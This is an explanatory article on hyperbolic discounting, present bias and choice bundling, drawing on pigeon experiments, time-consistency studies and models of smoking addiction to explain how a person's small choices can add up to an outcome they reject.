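# Hyperbolic discounting and choice bundling: how one person's small choices add up to an outcome they reject

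## How one person's small choices can add up to an outcome they reject

Hyperbolic discounting is a way of valuing delayed rewards in which a short wait removes much of a reward's value and a further wait removes little more. Choice bundling means treating a series of similar choices as one choice between whole series. Psychologists and economists study both to understand how a person can make a series of small decisions, each of which suits them at the time, and end up with an outcome they would not have chosen.

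*The large implications of small financial decisions* (The Manila Times, 2019) gives the example of someone who spends 120 Philippine pesos on a milk tea every day, which adds up to 43,800 pesos a year. Each afternoon, the buyer prefers the tea to the 120 pesos. But if the same buyer had to choose on 1 January between a year of tea and 43,800 pesos, they might take the money.

In this pattern, a person prefers each choice when making it but would reject the whole series if asked to choose between it and an alternative they could really have had. A large total isn't enough to show this, because many people could look at the 43,800 pesos and decide that the tea was worth it.

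Addition alone cannot produce the pattern either. If each tea is worth more to the buyer than 120 pesos, then 365 teas are worth more than 43,800 pesos, provided that the buyer weighs teas and pesos the same way throughout and no purchase affects the next. The pattern must therefore have another cause. The buyer may give extra weight to whatever is near in time, so that a tea's worth depends on when they consider it. Each purchase may change later ones, for instance by dulling the taste for tea. Or the cost of each step may be too small to notice, so the buyer leaves it out of the comparison. These causes call for different remedies, and one cannot tell which applies from the size of the final bill.

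### From a hundred buyers to one

The best-known account of the pattern, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966) by the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn, is about many people's choices rather than one person's. Kahn was thinking of a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The trains were slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weather, so people drove, flew or took the bus when the weather was good and used the train when it was bad. The line did not earn enough to continue and closed in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

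Travellers decided one trip at a time, and no single trip could affect whether the line survived, but the railway company had to make one permanent decision based on all of them. Nobody had the chance to pay for what they valued most, a train that was available on a bad day. Kahn's test for such cases is to ask each resident how much they would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges exceed what people actually spent on fares, the closure was a market failure. Kahn found that his own pledge would have exceeded his spending. In general, a hundred consumers who each choose x can bring about a result a hundred times as large that they would have voted down. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* quotes Kahn blaming "the narrowness of the contexts in which he [the consumer] exercises his sovereignty".

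Part of Kahn's problem disappears when the choices belong to one person on a hundred days instead of a hundred travellers. A resident of Ithaca who foresaw the closure perfectly still could not prevent it by riding more often, because the other ninety-nine would go on driving. The tea buyer's outcome depends only on their own choices. They bear all the costs, get all the pleasures, and can ask themselves the large question whenever they like.

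The choices fall on different days, and Monday's buyer cannot make Friday's choice. Economists use the word internality for a cost or benefit that a person's choice imposes on them later and that the person ignores when choosing. Rasmusen (2012) explains the term by analogy with an externality, which falls on somebody else. He also describes a model of smoking by Gruber and Köszegi that treats one smoker as a succession of selves, linked by concern for each other and by the addictive effects of cigarettes. The analogy is limited because two neighbours in Ithaca could each promise to take the train if the other does, whereas Friday's buyer has no way to reward Monday's for holding back.

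### Three ways to discount

To discount a future reward is to count it for less because it comes later. Write A for the size of the reward and D for the delay. Three formulas dominate the field:

- Exponential discounting: the value is A × δ^D, where δ (delta) is a number no greater than 1. Every extra day removes the same proportion of what is left.
- Hyperbolic discounting: the value is A / (1 + kD). A larger k means more impatience, and value falls steeply at short delays and slowly at long ones.
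- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting: the value is A if the reward is immediate and β × δ^D × A if it comes at any later time. The factor β (beta) measures present bias, and a β below 1 marks down everything that is not happening now.

The table gives the present value of a reward of 100, using parameters that make all three formulas halve the value over the first day. The parameters in the last column are those the economist Laibson (2018) uses to build intuition.

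| Delay in days | Exponential (δ = 1/2) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 1/2, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 8.3 | 50 |

In the last two rows, from the tenth day to the eleventh, the exponential value halves again, the hyperbolic value drops by a twelfth, and the quasi-hyperbolic value stays the same. Someone who fitted the exponential column would care almost nothing about anything more than a week away, and few people are like that. People who are impatient about today are usually fairly patient about next month. Ericson and Laibson (2018) report in *Intertemporal Choice*, their survey of the field, that typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. Estimates of β vary a good deal, and one half is at the steep end. The estimate was 0.51 in a study of household saving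 and credit card borrowing, and about 0.8 in an experiment in which people chose how much work to do.

Laibson also works through a small example with these numbers. Putting effort e into a task brings an immediate disutility of e²/2 and a later benefit of e. A person planning for a future day discounts both equally, so β doesn't affect the comparison and the best plan is e = 1. When the day arrives, β halves only the benefit, so the best choice falls to e = 1/2, half the planned work. Measured by the plan, the day yields a net gain of 3/8 instead of 1/2. The loss on any single day is small, but someone who repeats this for a hundred days forgoes a quarter of the net gain the plan would have brought.

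### Why only a constant rate keeps a plan intact

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and can later change the plan. Suppose the weight this person gives a future pleasure depends on how far away it is. Even if nothing unexpected happens, the person will stick to the plan only if that weight falls at a constant rate, as in exponential discounting.

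Someone decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958. When 1957 arrives, both years are closer by the same amount, so both weights have risen. The person will keep to the plan if the ratio between the two weights is the same as it was in 1956. This holds for every pair of dates only if the passage of time multiplies all the weights by the same number, which is a property of the exponential function, k^t. (This k is a constant discount factor, unrelated to the k of the hyperbolic formula.) In the hyperbolic column of the table, the ratio changes. A reward keeps eleven twelfths of its value when a day is added to a ten-day wait, but only half when a day is added to no wait at all. So a person can prefer the larger-later reward from a distance and switch to the smaller-sooner one up close. This switch is called a preference reversal if no new information prompted it.

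Discounting causes this conflict only if the weight a person gives a reward depends on how far away it is. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September, which might matter to a man because the date is a certain distance away or because it is his birthday. Weights based on the birthday don't change as the date approaches, so they cause no conflict, whatever their shape. Ericson and Laibson accordingly call exponential discounting sufficient but not necessary for consistent preferences. They add that uncertainty can look like impatience. A person who is unsure how likely promised rewards are to vanish before they arrive may discount along a hyperbolic curve without having a self-control problem or wanting to restrict their own options. The shape of someone's discounting is therefore evidence of inner conflict but does not prove it.

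### Foreseeing one's own change of mind

Economists call such conflict dynamic inconsistency. In the simplest example, from Shefrin (2025), people put off until tomorrow what they could do today, then procrastinate again when tomorrow arrives. How they respond depends largely on whether they foresee this. A person who doesn't, whom Strotz calls a spendthrift, makes sensible plans and keeps abandoning them. Someone who does can use a commitment device, which removes or penalises a later option in advance, or replace the ideal plan with the best one they will actually follow. Strotz used a commitment device himself when he took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

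These two types are now called naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate the conflict with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, most people would tend to put the work off, as the quasi-hyperbolic formula predicts for any β below 7/8 if δ is 1. In February, the naive person expects to do the work on 1 April, while the sophisticated person foresees wanting to put it off.

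Most people seem to be partly aware of their present bias. In one study that Ericson and Laibson review, students predicted that they would start revising for an exam about two and a half days later than they thought ideal, which suggests some self-knowledge, but they started about two days later than they had predicted. People seem to follow through even less on savings plans. Out of every hundred employees in another study, 68 said they saved too little, 24 of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, and 3 had done so after four months. Some of them may have forgotten, as Ericson and Laibson point out, so the gap is not a reliable measure of naivety about present bias.

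Foreseeing one's own impatience does not always help. O'Donoghue and Rabin model an activity that a person must do exactly once. If the cost comes first, as with writing a paper, a sophisticated person, who foresees this impatience, is always better off than a naive one, who may keep postponing in the belief that tomorrow will be different. If the reward comes first, sophistication can do harm. A sophisticated person knows they will give in near the end, so they see less point in holding out just before then, and therefore less point the day before that, and so on back to the present. A naive person wrongly expects to hold out, so they wait longer and may end up better off.

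### Whose standard counts

Saying that the series of purchases turned out badly means favouring the tea buyer's judgement at one time over their judgement at another. The same person may reach three different verdicts on 1 January, in the queue and on 31 December.

Many economists side with the preferences a person holds beforehand. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the long-run perspective, meaning what you would wish now, if fully informed, about your own future behaviour. In practice, economists evaluate outcomes with β set to 1. The usual defence, according to Ericson and Laibson, is that these preferences are the ones that persist. For the work due on 1 April, the person holds one view on every day of February and March, and the other only on the day itself. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of slides, adds that hardly anyone says they intend to watch more television next year, or to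 exercise less. Strotz would also trust a person to divide spending between 1960 and 1970 if neither date is close, because nearness then cannot bias the judgement.

But Strotz thought this left the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable". He compared a person over time to a family of brothers with no neutral member to consult. The eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year he dies and the next eldest takes over. Whoever is in control can tie up the money in an irrevocable trust, or give his favourite brothers extra now because he knows they will be out of favour later.

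Others have argued that the planner can be the one in the wrong. Someone who swears off tea on 1 January is not thirsty at the time, and gives up a drink they would enjoy in the heat of July. Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, argues that a person's rule-making side can harm the impulsive side just as easily as the reverse, and warns of Immanuel Kant, who regulated his meals, his walk and his bedtime to the minute. Planning ahead can also serve indulgence. Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, studied consumers who find it hard to choose a luxury such as a cruise over a necessity such as saving for college, and who may therefore commit themselves to indulgence in advance. This is a good objection to equating the long-run view with thrift, but a weaker one to the long-run view itself, since these consumers are also acting on what they want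 beforehand.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, raises the more basic possibility that there is no true preference to discover, because people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into one judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question. If so, asking the tea buyer about the whole year partly creates the answer.

Hindsight is a biased guide to whether an earlier choice was a mistake. Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, argue that people discount the past as well as the future. Most would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than face one this evening. Suppose a person values a pleasure 10% less for each year that separates it from the present, in either direction. Today's pleasure then counts as 1 and a pleasure ten years ahead as 0.35. Ten years later the weights are reversed, and the person wishes they had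 saved more. This happens even to an exponential discounter who has followed a consistent plan exactly. Regret is therefore close to guaranteed and cannot by itself show that anyone made a mistake. Caplin and Leahy favour a compromise that gives some weight to the person's preferences at every date, and they call consulting only the current self a "dictatorship of the present".

A person's long-run and present perspectives often favor the same outcome. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that most of their comparisons do not depend on the long-run perspective, because one outcome is roughly better from all of a person's vantage points. The same is true of Laibson's effort example. Someone with β at one half who had to fix a single level of effort for a hundred days, starting today, would choose 0.99, almost exactly the level in the plan. Even with their full bias toward the present, that person rejects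 the series that their daily choices produce.

### Two tests

A supposed case of this pattern has to pass two tests. First, the person must have preferred each step when they took it, given what they knew and the alternatives they had. Someone who acted under pressure, or who was wrong about what they were buying, has a different problem.

The second question is whether the person rejects the combined outcome on reflection. They must compare it with an alternative that was available to them, counting the pleasures of the small choices as well as the downsides. They should also make the comparison when none of those pleasures is imminent. Later regret adds some support but is not enough alone. The evidence is strongest when the person objects beforehand and would still object partway through the series if they had to decide on all the remaining choices at once.

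The milk tea easily passes the first test. We can't tell whether it passes the second without asking the buyer. A buyer who weighs the 43,800 pesos against having tea on hot afternoons and decides to keep buying it has made no mistake.

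## Pigeons and people who switch to the smaller, earlier reward

If the tea buyer gives extra weight to rewards that are near in time, their preference should sometimes reverse as a purchase approaches. Psychologists first demonstrated such reversals in pigeons. Pigeons don't know what the experimenter hopes to find and haven't been taught to value patience, so their choices are fairly clean evidence of how delay affects the value of a reward.

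### How pecking rates suggested a hyperbola

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys. Each key gave grain for the first peck after an unpredictable interval, and the average interval differed between the keys. The birds divided their pecks in proportion to how often each key gave grain, a regularity known as the matching law. It also held when the keys gave different amounts. Chung and Herrnstein (1967), in *Choice and Delay of Reinforcement*, then made pigeons wait between the successful peck and the grain. Ainslie (2015) recounts that pecking rates were inversely proportional to these delays. By this rule, a pigeon that waits 4 seconds for grain on one key and 12 on the other pecks the first key three times as often.

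The psychiatrist George Ainslie extended the idea from streams of pecks to single choices. Economists had long known that people neglect the future, but Ainslie wrote in *Specious Reward* (1975) that they had speculated little about why and often blamed improvidence or a defect of will. Strotz had drawn a curve that fell steeply and then flattened, but gave no formula for it. The matching law suggested one. If pecking is inversely proportional to delay, the value of a single reward may be too. A reward of amount A after a delay D would then be worth A/D, which can't be quite right, because a reward with no delay would be infinitely valuable. Multiplying D by a constant k, for impatience, and adding 1 to the denominator gives the hyperbolic formula in the form that the psychologist James Mazur used in 1987, A/(1 + kD).

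This was a guess, since birds might not make a single irrevocable choice in the same way that they divide an hour of pecking. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) lists four testable predictions that follow from it. A hyperbola should fit choices better than an exponential curve does. Animals and people should switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both come closer. While they still prefer the larger reward, they should sometimes act to prevent the switch. And they should choose more patiently when they decide a whole series of choices at once. This last prediction is the basis of choice bundling, and researchers have studied it least.

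### A reversal in numbers

Suppose a person can have 50 on one date or 100 three days later, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. The table shows how much they value each reward as the dates approach. The last two columns show this for an exponential discounter who takes 10% off for each day of delay.

| Days until the earlier reward | Hyperbolic: 50 | Hyperbolic: 100 | Exponential: 50 | Exponential: 100 |
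|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 29.5 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 65.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 72.9 |

Ten days before the earlier reward, the hyperbolic discounter compares 50/11 with 100/14 and intends to wait for the 100. When the earlier reward arrives, they compare 50 with 100/4 and take the 50. With D days left until the earlier reward, the two values are equal when 50/(1 + D) = 100/(4 + D), which gives D = 2, so the preference switches two days before that reward. Over the ten days, the 50 becomes eleven times as valuable and the 100 only three and a half times.

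The exponential discounter makes the same choice in every row, as Strotz's argument implies. The larger reward is twice the size and comes three days later, so it is worth 2δ³ times as much as the smaller one. If δ is above about 0.79, the discounter always prefers the 100, and if δ is lower, always the 50.

A trader could make money from the hyperbolic discounter. Suppose this person owns a claim to the 50. Ten days before it is due, they would pay up to 2.6 to exchange it for a claim to the 100. On the day it is due, they would pay up to 25 more to change back. They prefer each swap when they make it, but end up with their original claim, less two fees. They would be better off without the swaps as judged at any point in time, so we don't have to decide which point's judgement should count. *The Arithmetic of Discounting* similarly argues that if banks discounted hyperbolically, a financier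 could profit by trading long-term debts against short-term ones, and the market would quickly push the banks towards exponential rates. Nobody trades systematically against most people's everyday plans, so the same pressure may not correct how they discount.

### Birds that removed their own temptation

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, offered pigeons two seconds of grain immediately or four seconds of grain after a four-second wait. The birds nearly always took the smaller reward. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two keys. After the same pause, one key led to the original choice and the other led to the larger reward alone. When the pause was short, the birds pecked the key that led to the original choice and then took the smaller reward. As the pause grew longer, they shifted to the other key.

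In Ainslie's experiment, *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), the birds could commit themselves in advance to waiting for a larger reward. Pecking a lit key brought a small reward immediately, and refraining brought a larger one later. Most birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then gave them a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it only stopped the tempting key from becoming available. Three of the ten birds learned to peck it consistently. They did not peck it when doing so had no effect on the tempting key.

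Those three pigeons were a minority, as Ainslie acknowledges in his *Annotated Bibliography*, though he adds that they learned the habit robustly. They show that an animal can act to prevent its own later choice, but we can learn little from three birds about how often animals do this. The bird also doesn't need to foresee its own weakness. When the early key lights up, both rewards are still some way off and the larger one is worth more, so the bird only has to learn which peck leads to it.

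A commitment device that relies on a penalty can backfire. In *Commitment using punishment (1996)*, pigeons could choose an arrangement under which taking the smaller reward also brought punishment. They chose this arrangement more often as the experimenters lengthened the wait. Occasionally, a bird that had chosen it took the smaller reward anyway and was punished.

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested this switch in six pigeons. Each bird chose between two seconds of access to grain after a delay of D seconds and four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so taking the earlier grain did not bring the next trial sooner. All six birds preferred the smaller reward when D was 0.01 seconds. The experimenters increased D in steps for three birds and in one jump to 12 seconds for the other three. All six switched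 to the larger reward on most or all trials, somewhere below a delay of 8 seconds.

The experimenters then brought D back down. Four birds returned to the smaller reward, but the other two kept choosing the larger one every time. With a fixed k, those two should have switched back. The experiment ran for 320 sessions over eleven months, and these two birds may have learned something about waiting or formed a habit.

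A reversal shows that discounting is not exponential, but it does not establish that the curve is a hyperbola. Mazur (1987) tested the shape more directly. He set a delay for the smaller reward, adjusted the delay of the larger one until the pigeon showed no preference, and repeated this with other delays. If pigeons discount exponentially, each second added to the smaller reward's delay should be matched by one more second for the larger, whereas if they discount hyperbolically, it should be matched by more than one. In the example above, the person is indifferent between 50 after D days and 100 after 1 + 2D days, so the delay for the 100 is 1 day if the 50 is immediate, 5 if it is two days away and 21 if it is ten days away. In Mazur's pigeons, too, the larger reward's delay rose by more than a second for each second added to the smaller one's.

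### From grain to money

Pigeons discount delayed rewards much faster than people do. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites an estimate that food loses 75% of its value for a pigeon in the first second of delay, which corresponds to a k of 3 per second in the hyperbolic formula. The same paper reports that in experiments where waiting brought three times as much food, rats chose to wait 20% of the time and pigeons 3%. Evidence from pigeons can therefore support claims about the shape of the human discount curve, but not about how fast people discount.

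People often show the same switch when they answer questions about money. Ainslie reports that people who would rather have $50 in one year than $100 in three years often do not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. The pure hyperbola allows these answers to differ, but the quasi-hyperbolic formula should give the same answer to both questions, because it gives extra weight only to immediate rewards and neither pair includes one.

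But money is an awkward reward to use. Ainslie describes one experiment in which people who received small sums during a laboratory session did not show reversals, and another in which people did when the reward was relief from a loud noise. The first group presumably could not spend the money until they left, whereas quiet is pleasant straight away. Ericson and Laibson trace a more general objection to the economist Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that someone who can borrow or lend at a given interest rate should be equally happy with £1 now and £1 plus interest in a year, however impatient they are for pleasures. Their choices about money would then reflect only the interest rate, not their impatience.

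### Asking the same person twice

Another weakness of most of these studies is that they ask all the questions on one day. A person might say today that they would take $100 now over $110 next week, but $110 in five weeks over $100 in four. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that they will switch to the $100 when the fourth week comes. But they may simply be short of cash today and expect to be paid within the month. If so, they will still prefer the $110 then.

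Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated these possibilities by bringing people back. Participants worked down a list of choices between $100 immediately and some other sum a week later, as the supplement to Halevy's paper shows, and also made choices between two later dates. When the earlier of those dates arrived, they chose again. Halevy distinguishes three properties:

- Stationarity: the person answers "now or in a week" in the same way as "in four weeks or in five", when asked both on one day.
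- Time invariance: the person answers "now or in a week" in the same way whenever the question comes up.
- Time consistency: the person makes the same choice between two fixed dates in advance as when the first date arrives.

Anyone whose preferences have two of these properties must have the third. The preferences of the person waiting for payday are time consistent but neither stationary nor invariant. Only a lack of time consistency makes people abandon their plans. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement on preferences and stationarity has none.

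At least half of Halevy's participants were time consistent, and a quarter of these were not stationary. Of those who changed their minds, about half had looked stationary on the first day. If exactly half the sample was consistent, a single-day test would have misjudged about three people in eight. In the pigeon experiments, Ainslie and Herrnstein changed the delay from one session to the next and never let a bird reconsider a reward it had already chosen. Strictly speaking, they therefore tested stationarity, and the two birds that did not switch back failed time invariance. Ainslie's early key and Rachlin and Green's two-stage choice come closer to showing a conflict within a single trial.

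*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) followed students over several weeks and compared their choices about money with their choices about tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters. Students divided the tasks between two future dates, then divided them again when the first date arrived. The second time, they gave the first date about 9% fewer tasks. The estimate of β was about 0.89 for effort and about 0.97 for money, which means almost no present bias for money. Students who put off more work were more likely to want a commitment device. This is good evidence that some people foresee a conflict between their plans and their later choices, and it suggests that experiments with money miss much of that conflict.

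*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, reports a similar result for food. In two home grocery delivery programmes, customers chose food in advance and again just before receiving it, and the two sets of choices differed substantially. Around half the customers accepted an offer to commit to their advance choices. Unlike among the students, those who changed their choices most were less likely to commit. They may not have realised how much they needed to.

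These experiments may understate the bias. Researchers usually collect both the early and the late decision and let chance determine which one counts, so a participant who chooses to do less work today may have to do it anyway. Reddinger (2025) compared decisions made two days before a workday with decisions made when the work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain.

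Pooled estimates of β depend heavily on which studies are included. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates, and found an average between 0.95 and 0.97. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) included other methods and found averages of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Its overall average was 0.87 after correcting for the tendency to publish striking results.

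These estimates imply very different losses. In Laibson's effort example, a person loses (1 − β)² of the planned net gain. That is 25% when β is 0.5, about 12% when it is 0.66, and 0.25% when it is 0.95. Hardly anyone would notice or object to a loss of 0.25%, so a person can be measurably present-biased without having a problem worth solving.

Everyday behaviour outside the laboratory is weak evidence on whether people are biased towards the present. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that such data can be used to estimate the product βδ quite precisely, but not β (present bias) and δ (ordinary discounting) separately. A person who buys too little of something that pays off later might be present-biased or just impatient in general, and only a present-biased person would want to change their behaviour.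 The paper recommends looking for preference reversals directly, or for people's willingness to restrict their own options.

### Uncertainty, changing moods and bad arithmetic

People who have no conflict with their later selves can still show a discount curve close to a hyperbola, for several reasons. One is uncertainty about whether a promised reward will arrive. If the risk per day is constant and known, a person should discount exponentially. Sozou (1998), in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, assumed that the person doesn't know the risk and thinks small risks are more likely than large ones. If their beliefs about the daily risk follow an exponential distribution with average k, the chance that the reward survives for D days is exactly 1/(1 + kD).

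Asked ten days ahead, this person gives the same values as a hyperbolic discounter, 4.5 for the 50 and 7.1 for the 100. But they don't switch to the smaller reward when the tenth day comes. Both rewards have survived until then, which suggests that the risk was low all along. The chance that the 100 survives three more days is now 11/14, so it is worth 79 to them, against 50 for the smaller reward. A hyperbolic discounter would value it at 25. Someone who reasons like this will take money from a stranger at once but wait for a promise that has held up so far, and neither choice is a mistake. Uncertain survival may explain a good part of what people say about hypothetical sums, but it cannot explain why the students in Augenblick and colleagues' study moved work away from a date once it arrived.

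Another possible explanation is that patience varies at random. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models a borrower who draws a new discount factor each period and plans for this, for example by repaying early if they feel patient and late if they don't. The borrower follows these plans, so their preferences are time consistent even though their choices look changeable. Random patience should sometimes make people more patient than they expected, and it gives them a reason to keep their options open. The drift towards less work and the customers who gave up the chance to change their grocery orders are therefore evidence that random patience isn't the complete explanation.

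Behaviour alone does not always distinguish this borrower from a present-biased one. Chatterjee and Garrett show that a borrower who is certain of being patient next time, but never is, acts exactly like a fully naive person with present bias. Earlier work on credit markets concluded that present-biased people borrow too much and repay too late. But when Chatterjee and Garrett judge the outcome by the borrower's actual impatience, they often find that consumption comes too late, because the contract is designed for someone more patient. And if the borrower's beliefs about their future patience are correct, no regulator facing the same constraints as the lenders could make them better off.

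Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that much of the hyperbolic curve comes from errors in arithmetic. They asked people to value sums that shrink by a fixed percentage a given number of times and are then paid immediately. Because there is no delay, impatience cannot affect the answers. People still took off too much for a few rounds of shrinking and too little for many, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Those who made larger errors also showed more of this pattern in ordinary choices over time. This is a serious problem for studies that infer present bias from how people price delayed money. If such errors explained all of the pattern, help with the arithmetic would be a better remedy than a commitment device.

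Mistakes in arithmetic explain the other evidence less convincingly. Pigeons do not calculate percentages. Students who twice divide the same kind of work between the same two dates face much the same calculation each time, so such mistakes alone give them no obvious reason to lighten the nearer day.

### Rivals that keep the reversal

Ariel Rubinstein, an economist, proposed that people often compare options one feature at a time instead of discounting. If the dates look similar and the amounts do not, they choose by amount. Ten days and thirteen days look similar, so the person picks the 100. "Now" and "in three days" look different, so the person may pick the earlier date. This account predicts the same switch as hyperbolic discounting in that case but different choices elsewhere. Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"? The Case of Hyperbolic Discounting*, asked students whether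 they would rather have $467 on a given date or $607.07 a year later, and also whether they would wait one extra day, a year ahead, for 39 cents more. A hyperbolic discounter who would wait the year for the larger sum should certainly wait the day for 39 cents, because a single day so far off barely reduces the value of the money to them. The students were less willing to wait the day than the year, presumably because 39 cents looked like no difference.

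If Rubinstein is right, the tea buyer will still plan one thing on Sunday and do another on Friday, because the dates stop looking alike as they approach. But the remedy changes, because someone could make the plan and the choice match by describing the options differently.

Some economists attribute present bias to arousal, arguing that people discount steadily until hunger or craving makes one reward suddenly more valuable. People do tend to choose the sooner reward when they are aroused, but Ainslie doubts that this explains the general pattern. Putting off paperwork isn't exciting, and buying a house against one's better judgement takes longer than arousal lasts. Arousal also often results from a decision, as when a person starts to crave something only after finding an excuse to indulge. Ainslie and these economists agree that preferences reverse, but disagree about the cause.

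A related theory holds that resisting temptation is itself unpleasant. A person may agree today and tomorrow that kale is better for them than ice cream, yet dislike refusing the ice cream in the freezer. Ericson and Laibson class such temptation models as time consistent, although the person would like to restrict their own options. A person's wish to commit in advance therefore doesn't prove that their preferences reverse. Either theory may lead to the same practical advice for the buyer who passes the tea shop every afternoon, which is to take another route.

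Read (2001) offers another explanation in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* He points out that most studies measure every delay from today, so the longer delays are also the longer intervals. When he divided a long interval into shorter ones, people discounted more in total over the parts than over the whole, but they were no more impatient about the first part than about later ones. If this is right, moving both rewards further away while keeping the gap between them fixed should not change anyone's choice, and preferences should not reverse as the date approaches. That prediction conflicts with the evidence from fixed gaps, including Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment with pigeons, so Read's account is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

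But it creates a different way for small choices to add up badly. Suppose someone marks down a reward by 20% for any eight-month wait but by only 35% for a two-year wait. They would take 160 in two years over 100 now, because the 160 is worth 104 to them. If they must instead decide every eight months whether to let the 100 grow by 17%, they refuse each time, because 117 in eight months is worth only 94 to them. Accepting all three times would also have given them 160 after two years. They refuse the larger reward when it is split into three choices, even though they are no more impatient about today than about next year.

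## The smoker who means to quit tomorrow

Smoking is a better case than daily milk tea for asking why someone keeps making a choice they reject, because most smokers say they are unhappy with their habit, while most daily milk tea buyers are probably content with theirs. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) collects figures from the United States in the early 1990s. Eight in ten smokers wanted to quit, and the average smoker tried to about once every eight and a half months. More than half of serious attempts failed within a week.

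There are at least three explanations for why someone smokes today. Smokers may give too much weight to the pleasure of the next cigarette, they may fail to consider how each cigarette affects the days that follow, or they may foresee the consequences and still find smoking worthwhile. These explanations imply different things about whether smokers plan to quit, whether they would want help, and how they respond when the government announces a tax rise.

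### One more cigarette, then none

Suppose a day's cigarette gives pleasure worth 6 immediately and does harm worth 10 later. The smoker has a present bias of β = 0.5 and otherwise doesn't discount. Today the harm counts as 5, so smoking has a net value of 1. But the pleasure and harm of tomorrow's cigarette are both in the future, so they count as 3 and 5, and the smoker prefers to abstain tomorrow by a margin of 2. When tomorrow comes, the pleasure counts as 6 again and the harm still counts as 5, so the smoker prefers to smoke.

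A naive smoker thinks the best plan is to smoke today and quit tomorrow, and expects to follow it. The next morning they make the same plan again. After thirty days they have smoked thirty cigarettes and are 120 worse off by their own long-run standard, though they never chose to smoke for a month. They would not choose even two days of smoking, because from today's point of view those two days bring 9 in pleasure (6 today and 3 tomorrow) and 10 in harm (5 from each cigarette). If today's choice also determined tomorrow's, they would quit today, even with the same bias.

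A sophisticated smoker with the same β knows that they will smoke tomorrow. In this example, knowing this does not help them abstain, because today's cigarette has no effect on tomorrow's temptation. But they would pay up to 2 today for a commitment device that prevented them from smoking tomorrow. The naive smoker would pay nothing, since they already expect to abstain.

Teenagers' forecasts of their own smoking are the clearest sign of naivety that Gruber and Köszegi report. Of American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expectations did not predict quitting, since 74% of those who expected to have stopped were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

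### How a first cigarette can last a lifetime

Real cigarettes affect later temptation. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) model past smoking as having two effects. It makes a person worse off whether or not they smoke now, and it makes abstaining more painful.

In one of their examples, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, and a person is hooked in any period if they smoked in the one before. If we take a period to be a year, smoking gives a pleasure of 8 in the first year, when the person is young, and 1 in every later year. A hooked person loses 3 in a year of smoking and 12 in a year of abstaining, after which they are no longer hooked. Each further year of smoking therefore has a net value of −2, while quitting brings a single loss of 12.

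Someone without present bias would never start smoking. If they were already hooked, they would quit, because smoking forever at −2 a year is worth −20 to them. But the cost of quitting next year counts as 10.8 today, which is more than the 8 they would gain.

The naive person also expects to quit next year, but counts the loss from quitting as only 5.4, so they start. A year later, quitting immediately would mean a loss of 12, while smoking for one more year and then quitting seems to mean a loss of 2 + 5.4 = 7.4. They put it off, and the calculation is the same every year after that. By their long-run standard, their life as a smoker is worth −10, while never starting would have been worth 0.

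The sophisticated person knows that once hooked they would never quit, because a lifetime of smoking would then look like a loss of 11 and quitting a loss of 12. Smoking for the first year would therefore commit them to later losses that count as 9 today, which outweigh the pleasure of 8, so they don't start.

Foresight can also do harm in this model. If the pleasure is 1.7 in every year, O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the naive person never starts and the sophisticated one smokes for life. The naive person weighs the 1.7 against the burden of quitting next year, which counts as 5.4. The sophisticated person believes they will smoke from next year on whatever they do now, so starting today adds only one year of being hooked. The harm from that year counts as 1.35, less than the pleasure of 1.7, so they might as well start.

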